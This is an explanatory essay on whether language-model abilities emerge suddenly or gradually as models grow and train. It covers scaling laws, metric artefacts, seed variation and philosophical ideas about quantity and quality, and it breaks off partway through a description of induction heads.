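# Gradual parameter change and qualitative capability change in neural networks

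## What changes during training, and what would count as a change in kind?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with random parameters and changes them slightly, many thousands or millions of times, until the function turns inputs into useful outputs. A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and produces probabilities for what comes next. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into it. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, programmers specify only the learning algorithm, and the finished parameters still look like billions or trillions of random numbers.

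Some abilities of these networks nevertheless seem to appear suddenly. Researchers disagree about whether the small adjustments add up to changes in kind, partly because they use the word "kind" in several senses. Philosophers have argued about the general question since antiquity, and physicists have a strict version of it.

### How training works

Let θ stand for the full list of parameters. One gradient step replaces the old list with a new one:

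θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here L is the loss, the number that training minimises. The gradient ∇L records, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased a little. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient adjusts all the parameters together in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the step. For a short enough step, the loss falls by about η‖∇L‖², where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient, so training progresses quickly where the gradient is large and very slowly where it is close to zero. In practice, the software estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and popular optimisers such as Adam rescale it for each parameter. Single steps are therefore noisy, and some raise the loss.

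A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns some probability p to the token that comes next in the text, and the surprise at that position is −ln p. The surprise is 0.69 when p is one half, 4.61 when p is one in a hundred, and zero when p is 1. The loss is the average surprise over all positions, which some authors call log-perplexity.

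Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a huge corpus of text, which makes up most of its training data. Post-training covers the later stages that shape its behaviour, such as practice on example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good answers. Post-training starts from the pretrained parameters and usually keeps adjusting them by gradient steps, with a different loss. Throughout training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at one moment. Researchers can later test these to see what the network could do after, for example, 1,000 or 100,000 steps.

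### Training time and scale

Researchers also compare networks of different scale, where scale means the size of the whole training effort, in parameters, data or computing operations. The loss falls very regularly as scale grows. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall, and a common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from a set of trained models. E is the loss that would remain at unlimited scale, because text is partly unpredictable however well one models it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this form in 2022 and put α at about 0.34. With that value, ten times as many parameters shrink the term A/N^α to about 46 per cent of what it was, whether the starting point is a small model or a giant one. This is the mark of a power law: equal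 multiples of scale always bring equal proportional gains, and no size is special. If some ability has a threshold size, the formula for the average loss will not show it.

A graph of loss against scale looks much like a graph of loss against training time, and discussions of sudden abilities often conflate the two. The training-time graph shows a single network, with neighbouring points representing checkpoints a few gradient steps apart. In an ordinary scaling study, each point is a separate network with a different number of parameters, trained from its own random starting values rather than gradually enlarged from a smaller network.

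The most quoted example of a sudden ability comes from comparing models of different sizes. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, recount the figures for three-digit addition: a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the second, and the figures include no model between them, so they don't show whether a model with 50 billion parameters would have scored 15 per cent or 70. Because these are three separate networks, the figures also don't show whether the largest one acquired the skill slowly or abruptly during its own training.

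Anyone who claims that an ability appears suddenly therefore has to say what variable it is plotted against. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines an ability as a measured quantity A_s, the average score of a model M_s on a stated distribution of questions under a stated scoring rule. The index s can be scale, training time, data diversity, prompt length or the amount of post-training. Changing the questions, the scoring rule or the index may change the shape of the curve.

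### Four meanings of "qualitative change"

Writers on the subject use the phrase for at least four different things.

- A score jumps. Accuracy on some test rises steeply within a short stretch of training or a narrow range of scale.
- A new mechanism forms. The parameters come to carry out a computation that they did not carry out before. Zhao wants evidence from intervention for this: disabling a component should remove the ability, and restoring it should bring the ability back.
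- The change defies prediction. Nobody could have extrapolated it from earlier measurements. This depends on the forecaster's methods as much as on the network, so a better method can turn an unpredictable change into a predictable one while the network stays exactly the same.
- A new type of task becomes possible. People can use the model for something that its predecessors could not do well enough to matter.

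The jump in three-digit addition clearly meets some of these criteria but may not meet others. The score rose from 8 to 80 per cent. It is less clear whether this could have been predicted, since Stanford researchers later found that accuracy on the individual digits had risen smoothly, but only after the jump was already known. Either way, the practical change is hard to deny, because a calculator that is wrong nine times in ten is useless, and CSET points out that such all-or-nothing scores often matter more to users than the smooth ones. The scores don't show whether the largest model adds by a method that the smaller ones lack or by the same method with fewer mistakes.

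A network's mechanism can also change while its score stays the same. For example, a network might first memorise a table of sums and later develop a general procedure for carrying digits. It would get full marks on the table before, during and after the switch, so only a test on new sums would reveal the difference. This is roughly what happens in grokking, where a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

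Krakauer and colleagues think that only the internal kind of change should be called "emergence". They say a system has emergent properties when its parts organise themselves so that a new and much shorter description predicts its behaviour. In fluid dynamics, their model case, a physicist can ignore the position and momentum of every molecule and work with mass, pressure and a few other bulk quantities. This does not require an abrupt change. They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold: new organisation as parts accumulate, a rapid transition to such an organisation, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the reuse of skills from one task in another. Only the second condition involves suddenness, and it also requires a new organisation.

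They do cite one result in networks that they find persuasive. Some networks show "double descent", in which the loss on fresh data falls, rises and then falls again as model size grows. In unpublished work, Guth and Ménard found that the peak of this curve coincides with a change in the spectrum of the network's weights or learned features, from exponential to scale-free. This is evidence of reorganisation inside the network, which benchmark scores alone could not provide.

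Their standard is right for explaining a network, but less obviously right for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Whoever makes that decision may need to know about a dangerous new ability long before anyone understands how it works.

### The continuity argument

There is a simple argument that nothing truly discontinuous can happen during ordinary training. Take a network with a fixed, finite number of parameters, built entirely from smooth operations. The probability p(y | x; θ) of an answer y to an input x is then a smooth function of the parameters. Within any bounded region of parameter values some constant K therefore limits how fast it can change:

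|p(y | x; θ_new) − p(y | x; θ_old)| ≤ K ‖θ_new − θ_old‖ = K η ‖∇L(θ_old)‖

Halving the learning rate halves the limit on the right. If the steps are small enough, no single step can raise the network's chance of answering correctly from negligible to high.

"Sudden" must then mean short relative to the run. Suppose a run has one million steps, and no step changes the probability of a correct answer by more than 0.0001. A rise from 0.01 to 0.99 then takes at least 9,800 steps. On a graph of the whole run, 9,800 steps take up less than one per cent of the width, so the curve looks almost vertical. A researcher who saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps could easily find the ability absent in one and present in the next.

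Even under this argument, an unlucky training step in a steep region can noticeably damage the model, because K may be very large and real learning rates are finite. Some common activation functions have a corner in their graph, but the argument still holds for them because they are continuous. Mixture-of-experts models are a more serious exception. They send each token to a few of many sub-networks, so a tiny change in the parameters can redirect a token and make the output jump.

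A thresholded answer can flip even when every condition holds. Users mostly see only the chosen token, not the probabilities behind it. Suppose the software always picks the likelier of two candidate tokens. If one gradient step raises the correct token's probability from 0.4999 to 0.5001, the printed answer changes from wrong to right and its grade from 0 to 1, while the loss on that token only falls from 0.6933 to 0.6929. In Zhao's equivalent example for scale, a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, z = a log s + b, but the result of any test based only on whether z has passed a cut-off jumps from 0 to 1. The flip is a real change for anyone who relies on the answer, but it doesn't require a large change inside the network.

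We can also infer little about whole training runs from continuity between steps. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites experiments by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as re-randomizing all of them. Tiny differences compound over thousands of steps, much as they do in weather models, so two runs that begin almost identically can end at quite different parameters even though each changes smoothly from step to step. The argument from continuity doesn't apply at all across models of different sizes, because no path of small steps connects them.

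### Strict phase transitions in physics

Many papers on neural networks call a sudden change a phase transition, by analogy with boiling or freezing. Physicists define a phase transition more strictly, as a point where a quantity such as the free energy stops being a smooth function of temperature or pressure. In the standard models, a finite system never reaches such a point. Its properties come from a finite sum over its possible states, and the sum is smooth because each term varies smoothly with temperature. A true break can appear only in the limit where the number of particles goes to infinity. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, which is enough that no thermometer could distinguish its smooth change from a true break.

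The physicist Philip Anderson made this limit central to *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), a famous essay against the idea that science consists of working out the consequences of a few basic laws. He accepted that everything obeys those laws but denied that one could start from them and reconstruct the world. He illustrated this with a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second, so over time it has no preferred orientation, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and inverts at a tenth of that frequency. Nobody had measured inversion in phosphorus trifluoride, although theory says it must occur. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, keeps its handedness for good, and a chemist has to disregard the symmetry. The laws are the same throughout the series and no single molecule marks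 the break, but the molecules at either end need different descriptions.

Atomic nuclei are an intermediate case. Anderson wrote that three, four or ten particles have no rigorously definable shape, and a nucleus that behaves like a rotating football is only approaching the behaviour of a large body.

Zhao applies the same idea to networks. For each finite s, the ability curve is smooth in some control variable λ, such as the diversity of the training tasks, but as s grows the curves approach a step at a critical value λ_c. For example, the curve 1/(1 + e^(−s(λ−λ_c))) climbs from 10 to 90 per cent over a window of width 4.4/s, which is 0.44 when s is 10 and 0.0044 when s is 1,000. Strictly, then, evidence for a phase transition requires a family of systems whose transition window keeps narrowing as they grow, so one steep curve from one network is not enough. It is also unclear which feature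 of a network should correspond to N, since parameters, unlike water molecules, are not interchangeable.

### The older idea of quantity and quality

Aristotle gave philosophy its first vocabulary for such changes by distinguishing what a thing is potentially from what it is actually. Bronze, for example, is potentially a statue before the sculptor starts. He also distinguished two grades of potential. A child can learn grammar, while a sleeping grammarian already knows it but is not using it. An untrained network resembles the child, while a network resembles the sleeping grammarian if it has a latent capability, which is one that its parameters already support but ordinary prompting does not show.

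The claim that changes of amount become changes of kind comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. He used the term "measure" for the union of a quality with a range of quantity. In *Science of Logic*, he held that the amount can vary within this range while the thing stays what it is. Past a certain point it becomes something else, which has its own range, and the successive points form a "nodal line". The quality changes in a leap even though the quantity changes gradually. His best-known illustration, which Burbidge (1997) quotes in *On rupture, closure and dialectic*, is that cooling water does not harden into ice little by little.

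In *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart (1910) argues that the leap has to be instantaneous because a thing either has a quality or lacks it. A kettle of water turns to steam gradually only because different parts of the water change at different times. On this reading, the leap is instantaneous because things are sorted into two classes, regardless of how the water changes. A yes-or-no verdict on a network's answer changes instantly for the same reason.

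Friedrich Engels turned Hegel's idea into a law of nature. In *Dialectics of Nature*, a set of manuscripts written between 1873 and 1886, he proposed that qualitative change occurs only through the addition or subtraction of matter or motion, at points "exactly fixed for each individual case". Water, for example, becomes steam when heated enough and ice when cooled enough. Engels thought most physical constants were names for such points. His favourite examples came from chemistry. Laughing gas and nitric anhydride both consist of nitrogen and oxygen, and differ only in that the second has five times as much oxygen, yet the first is a gas and the second a crystalline solid.

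The usual objection to this "law" is that it describes a pattern without explaining when or why it holds. Nobody can use it to derive the boiling point of water, or to tell which substances will change abruptly and which will soften gradually, as glass does. McTaggart traced the gap to Hegel, who in his view assumed without demonstrating it that pushing a quantity past some limit must change a quality. *Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development* illustrates the practical problem with an example from American property law. A town can tighten its land-use rules bit by bit until they go too far, and it is hard to predict when that will happen.

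Engels expected critics to call the law trivial, and replied that stating it in universal form was an achievement. He also claimed Dmitri Mendeleev's prediction of an element that chemists later discovered and named gallium as a success for the law. But Mendeleev got his figures from gaps in a table of known elements, and could not have worked out where to look from the general law.

Anderson's essay ends by citing Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. Unlike Engels, Anderson had a theory of why this happens in one class of systems. In a large enough body, fixed relations among the parts lower the body's energy, and switching to another arrangement with equally low energy can take longer than the age of the universe. Even so, he noted, physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had all the laws they needed.

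Machine learning took its vocabulary for emergence from this essay. CSET traces the borrowing through the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who credited Anderson when he defined emergence as qualitative change arising from increases in scale. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, notes that the 2022 paper that made "emergent abilities" a common phrase also cites Anderson. Krakauer and colleagues complain that the field mostly left behind Anderson's reason for calling more "different", which was that new variables and rules describe a large system without reference to its parts. Zhao responds by treating emergence in a network as a hypothesis that needs a measured quantity, a mechanism and a predicted threshold, and does not accept it as an explanation.

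## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow, or does the scoring make it look so?

The idea that language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow became popular in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) surveyed published test results and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the curve of the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. According to *Emergence*, the survey was cited more than 5,500 times within four years.

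Critics replied that the models improve steadily and that the jumps come from strict scoring, which hides progress until it is nearly complete. Later experiments with hundreds of networks of each size suggest that a network may instead acquire an ability by chance, with a probability that depends on its size.

### The jumps that started the debate

Wei and colleagues collected results for five families of models: GPT-3 from OpenAI, LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind. Models in a family share a design and a training method but differ in size. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the text with no change to its parameters. The researchers called an ability emergent if scores stayed near the level of guessing across a wide range of sizes and then rose well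 above it.

The survey measured scale mainly by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a summary for general readers, puts the thresholds at about 10²² operations for arithmetic and college-level exams, and about 10²⁴ for identifying the meaning of a word in context. The exams are MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

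These thresholds are approximate because each family has few models. The table shows the largest model that scored near chance (near zero for arithmetic) and the next larger model, using the sizes that Wei and colleagues list.

| Test | Family | Last model near guessing | Next model in the family | Increase in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10²² operations | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10²² | 1.9 times |
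| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion, 2.3 × 10²² | 69 billion, 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 times |
| Exams | Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10²² | 280 billion, 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 times |
| Exams | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion, 8.5 × 10²¹ | 70 billion, 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 times |
| Word in context | PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10²³ | 540 billion, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |

The exam scores could have risen gradually or all at once, anywhere within a 43-fold or 66-fold range. The arithmetic rows also show that the amount of training computation doesn't fix the threshold. GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters and LaMDA with 29 billion took almost exactly the same computation to train, but only GPT-3 had begun to get sums right. Similarly, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat guessing on 14 tasks where much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training data, with more code and more languages,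 and gained from splitting numbers into single digits. The threshold therefore depends on how a model is trained as much as on which ability is tested.

The word-in-context test is the best example of a failed prediction. GPT-3's score stayed at the level of guessing as the model grew to 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the cause was the model's design or the practice of training only on the next token, and they proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded on the test at 540 billion parameters without that change.

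Wei and colleagues also counted techniques as emergent if they help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, began to help in models trained with around 10²³ operations. Training on written instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped models trained with 10²³ operations. These cases are weaker evidence of a jump, because a technique's benefit is the difference between two scores, which can pass from negative to positive while both scores rise smoothly.

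Two of the survey's authors manually sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, to see how common jumps were. They found no clear pattern in which types of task showed jumps. A fairly low share of mathematics tasks did, even though some of the first examples came from arithmetic.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

The main reply came a year later from three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Their explanation begins with an answer that is several tokens long, such as a large number. Suppose the grader accepts it only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent of each other, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

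| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

On a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. Over the same steps, the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from five to three to one. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true score of 0.001 will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so the test usually won't show its progress up to that point.

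Schaeffer and colleagues then connect p to the size of the model. They suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, so that it equals (c/N)^a for some positive constants c and a. Because the loss on a token is −ln p, the exact-match score is

A(N) = p^L = exp(−L (c/N)^a)

The graph of this formula stays near zero for small N and then climbs, even though the formula contains no threshold size. The longer the answer, the larger the model has to be before the climb begins.

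The three-digit sums mentioned earlier can be used to check the formula without knowing L, because −ln of a score gives the total loss over the whole answer. Models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1, 8 and 80 per cent. The total loss is 4.61 for the smallest model and 2.53 for the middle one, which makes a about 0.78. Extending the same power law to 175 billion parameters gives a total loss of about 0.34 and a score of about 72 per cent. The real score was 80, so the apparent leap is roughly what steady improvement would produce. The estimate is fragile because it rests on two points. If the smallest model had scored 1.5 per cent instead of 1, the forecast would have been 63. The formula was also devised after the results were known.

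Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independent tokens is false. In a long addition, for example, a carrying mistake in one digit makes the next digit more likely to be wrong. They use the formula to reproduce the general shape of the published curves and don't claim an exact fit.

### Rescoring old jumps and making new ones

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, because outsiders could query it. They asked models of several sizes to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and to add pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact matching, accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. Under this measure, the improvement looked gradual. They also generated more test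 questions and found that every model scored above chance even under exact matching. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, consistent with p^L.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined which scores produce jumps across BIG-bench. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring methods, only four showed emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, and two of the four accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases. Those two were exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and nothing otherwise. The 92 per cent figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use these two scores, since a very common score will account for many of the jumps whatever their cause.

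Schaeffer et al. (2023) rescored LaMDA's outputs, which BIG-bench had published, using the Brier score instead of the multiple-choice grade. The Brier score is based on the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the truth, so it improves with even a small shift of probability to the right option. The jumps disappeared on the tasks they tried.

They also pointed out that some curves will jump by chance because there are so many. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and results from about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 possible curves.

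Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, larger networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. Another set classified handwritten characters, and its accuracy on single characters rose steadily. When the researchers required several correct answers in a row, the steady rise became a jump. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, nobody had previously claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, and vision researchers don't use such harsh scores.

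These experiments show that a scoring method can create a jump that is absent from the underlying performance, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to explain

The p^L formula doesn't help with exams like MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, so L is 1 and nothing compounds. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and a second group of colleagues, including Schoelkopf, looked for the cause in the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a mark. They describe a grader that starts with the probability the model gives to the right option out of everything it could write. The grader then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add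 up to 1. The model earns the mark if the right option has the highest probability.

When a model's most probable option counts as its answer, the mark also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose it gives the right option of four a probability of 0.4. It gets the mark if the other 0.6 is split evenly, since each wrong option then has 0.2, but not if one wrong option has all 0.6. A larger model can even score worse than a small one while giving the right option a higher probability. A small model might put most of its probability on text that isn't one of the options, leaving 0.02 for the right option and 0.01 for each wrong one, and still get the mark. A larger model that gives the right option 0.30 and one tempting wrong option 0.35 misses the mark, although its probability for the right option is fifteen times as high.

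To measure the effect, Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from five families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how strongly the score on each question correlated with training computation. On one set of science questions, about 90 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the raw log-probability of the right option. Only 40 per cent did after the rescaling step, and converting the result to right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlation further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

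The Brier score did not restore predictability, because it also uses the rescaled probabilities. This complicates the 2023 argument, in which switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear. A score can change smoothly with scale and still be hard to forecast. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because shifts in probability from one wrong option to another don't cancel out. Such a shift may or may not change the mark, depending on whether either option was close to overtaking the right one.

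Wei and colleagues had seen a related pattern in LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together across the smaller models, then diverged at a certain size, where accuracy rose substantially. One reading is that the smaller models had learned what an answer looks like, and the larger ones had begun to tell right answers from wrong ones. That would be a real change in ability, but it could not be detected from the log-probability of the right option alone.

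### Training many networks of the same size

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues at Harvard (2026) instead trained networks from 200 random seeds at each size. A seed fixes a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to add long numbers. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40.

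At many sizes, some networks successfully applied the method to the longer sums and others largely failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at the size where successful networks began to outnumber failing ones.

A made-up example shows how this misleads people who train one model per size. Suppose successful networks score 90 per cent and failed ones 5, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The average over many seeds climbs evenly, from 13.5 to 30.5, 47.5, 64.5 and 81.5, but no network at the middle size scores near 47.5. A researcher with one network per size would see only 5s and 90s, perhaps 5, 5, 90, 90, 90, and might conclude that the third size was the threshold. A colleague with other seeds could put it at the second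 or the fourth. In the real experiments, Zhao and colleagues found some seeds whose results improved almost in a straight line as size increased, and others whose results jumped suddenly.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored the networks by a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over the test. This suggests that exact matching does not create them. The p^L formula fails here because it assumes a single p for each network size. If half the networks have a p of 0.99 and half have 0.5, the average p is 0.745, and the formula gives a score of 5 per cent on ten-token answers, whereas the true average is 45 per cent.

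The experiments also showed a different type of threshold, with highly successful runs appearing abruptly once the networks had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads (parallel units within a layer) in each layer. On a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, single-layer networks never managed sequences longer than those in training, however wide they were. Some minimum size seems necessary, but it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. A jump in a single series of models may therefore be weak evidence about the smallest model that could have learned the skill.

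Repeating this with large language models would cost far too much, so the group approximated it with two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and exam questions from MMLU. They used 80 random seeds for most settings. With 5 per cent exam questions in the mixture, nearly all the smaller models scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, one cluster stayed near zero and another reached 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, every run scored around the level of guessing or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with 10 per cent. The loss on the exam questions also formed clusters, which a statistical test confirmed, whereas the ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak.

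This evidence is suggestive but clearly limited. Guessing among four options scores 25 per cent, so the two clusters mostly reflect whether a model had learned to answer in the required form. Also, a model with two reset layers keeps nearly everything it learned in its first training, so it is a poor substitute for a model trained from scratch with a different seed.

The grammar experiments trained networks from scratch to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. English speakers move the main auxiliary verb ("does") to the front, but a network might instead move the first auxiliary ("doesn't"). Both rules fitted the training examples, but they gave different answers on the test sentences. Networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent, applying neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero.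 The added layers made the networks more systematic, but chance partly determined whether they learned the English rule.

Chance may also explain some curves that dip before they rise. Wei, replying to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, offered such curves as the type of result that no change of metric would make smooth. Zhao and colleagues found this shape on the counting task, where average accuracy fell and then recovered as networks grew wider. Among the successful runs, though, accuracy rose throughout. The average dipped because the number of successful runs temporarily fell.

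### Which reported jumps survive rescoring

The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic mostly disappears, in the sense that the number of wrong tokens falls gradually and small models turn out to have some ability. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute even this in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They find the edit-distance curves less regular than the description suggests. They also object that the graph showing small models above chance has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 look gentle. That rise is still a tenfold improvement between models of about 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. The larger test set removed the flat line at zero, but the steep rise remained.

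Berti and colleagues also object to edit distance itself, concluding that it measures resemblance between strings more than skill at arithmetic. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. This is a fair objection to scoring arithmetic by edit distance, but it weakens the 2023 argument less, because that argument required only some quantity that improves steadily while exact-match accuracy appears to leap.

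In their survey, Berti and colleagues also criticise the automatic "emergence score" that Schaeffer and colleagues used alongside Wei's labels in the BIG-bench study. The score divides the difference between the best and worst results by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models, and they say only cases above 100 counted as emergent. In their example, four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get 85 divided by 10, or 8.5, despite the obvious leap at the end. They would lower the cut-off to 20, which would still exclude this example. However, the BIG-bench study's conclusion doesn't depend much on the cut-off, because the jumps in the hand-labelled list were also tied to a few scoring methods.

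Berti and colleagues count only three tasks on which LaMDA's jumps vanished under the Brier score. Schaeffer and colleagues had no access to outputs from PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they couldn't rescore the exam jumps in Gopher and Chinchilla or the word-in-context jump.

LaMDA's ability to transliterate text into the International Phonetic Alphabet still improves abruptly when measured by loss, the kind of smooth measure critics call for. Wei notes that the loss on this task has a large kink at the same model size where the score jumps. The loss on modified arithmetic, another of his examples, is somewhat smoother. On both tasks, the loss was already falling among models whose answers were almost all wrong, but improvement sped up at the size where the score jumped.

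Wei and colleagues also reported that scores with partial credit jump on several tasks. This is weaker evidence than Berti and colleagues take it to be, because some partial-credit scores can themselves change sharply when a model improves only slightly. BLEU, a standard translation score, counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a perfect three-word answer can get zero because it contains no sequence of four words. In their simulations, a small rise in errors per token made BLEU fall sharply. A jump in French-to-English translation that Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2022 was also measured with BLEU, so it should be checked with a different measure.

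Better evidence comes from controlled training. Gu and others, whose work Berti and colleagues describe, mixed made-up biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies were too small a share of the text, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Past a critical share or model size, memorisation rose sharply, and the transition was visible in the loss on held-out text. Du and colleagues similarly found that jumps on exam benchmarks persist under continuous scores.

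Sun and Wang, also discussed in the survey, reached a different result using thousands of models from a public leaderboard. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition as size increased, and several curves were wavy. But their analysis pools models with different designs and training data. If each family has its own threshold, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did for arithmetic, pooling will combine many steep curves into a gradual one. The study is therefore good evidence against a universal size at which an ability appears, but much weaker evidence about any single family.

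### Is a threshold unreal if something smoother lies beneath it?

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from near zero to near certainty. Both changes are real, and the second is rapid because the hurdle makes one particular height matter.

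Many uses of language models also require a fully correct answer. Wei argues that it would be arbitrary to give partial credit for adding 15 and 23 and getting 37. Long chains of reasoning are like the ten-token answer, since one wrong step can spoil everything after it. A jump in such a score matters to users, but the vision experiments confirm that it need not reflect any reorganisation inside the network, because the researchers created the jump after training had finished.

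It matters why a cut-off was chosen. Sums are scored by exact match because someone using a calculator needs the exact answer. The cut-off for rebuilt photographs had no such basis, and the researchers could have moved the jump by choosing a different number. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether human judgements of quality have thresholds, and know of no study that has measured this.

A jump can also be hard to predict even when the underlying quantity changes smoothly. After the fact, one can nearly always find a transformation that straightens a curve. To make a useful prediction, a forecaster has to name the quantity beforehand, extend it to a larger model and convert it into the score that matters. In 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this for exact-match or multiple-choice scores. He noted that developers could forecast GPT-4's loss on some evaluations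 from models trained with about a thousandth of the computation, but that other behaviours were unpredictable even from models trained with half. One reason, according to Windows on Theory, is that people often don't know how to break a hard task into simpler parts until they have solved it, so they have no p to extrapolate.

How accurate a model must be to be useful can also depend on the user. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.7 gets a ten-token answer right about 3 per cent of the time, which makes it useless to someone who asks once and has to trust the reply. But someone who can check answers easily, as a programmer can by running the code, might ask a hundred times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is about 94 per cent. For a weaker model with a probability of 0.5 per token, that chance is only 9 per cent. Usefulness to this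 user therefore still rises steeply as models grow, but the rise comes at a smaller model size than the one-try score would suggest.

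## What happens inside a model when an ability appears during training?

Researchers study how a model acquires an ability by examining its components and its answers at successive checkpoints of a single training run. They have done this most thoroughly for induction heads, small circuits that let a language model continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text.

### The induction circuit

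A transformer uses attention heads to move information between positions in a text. Each position has a key, a list of numbers describing what the position contains. When a head processes a later position, it compares a query from that position with the earlier keys, then copies information from the earlier positions, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. Each head works on the output of the layers below.

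Take the sequence A B C A B ?, where the letters stand for any tokens at all. The repetition suggests that C comes next. A trained transformer can produce this prediction with two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The position that holds C now also holds the information that B came before.
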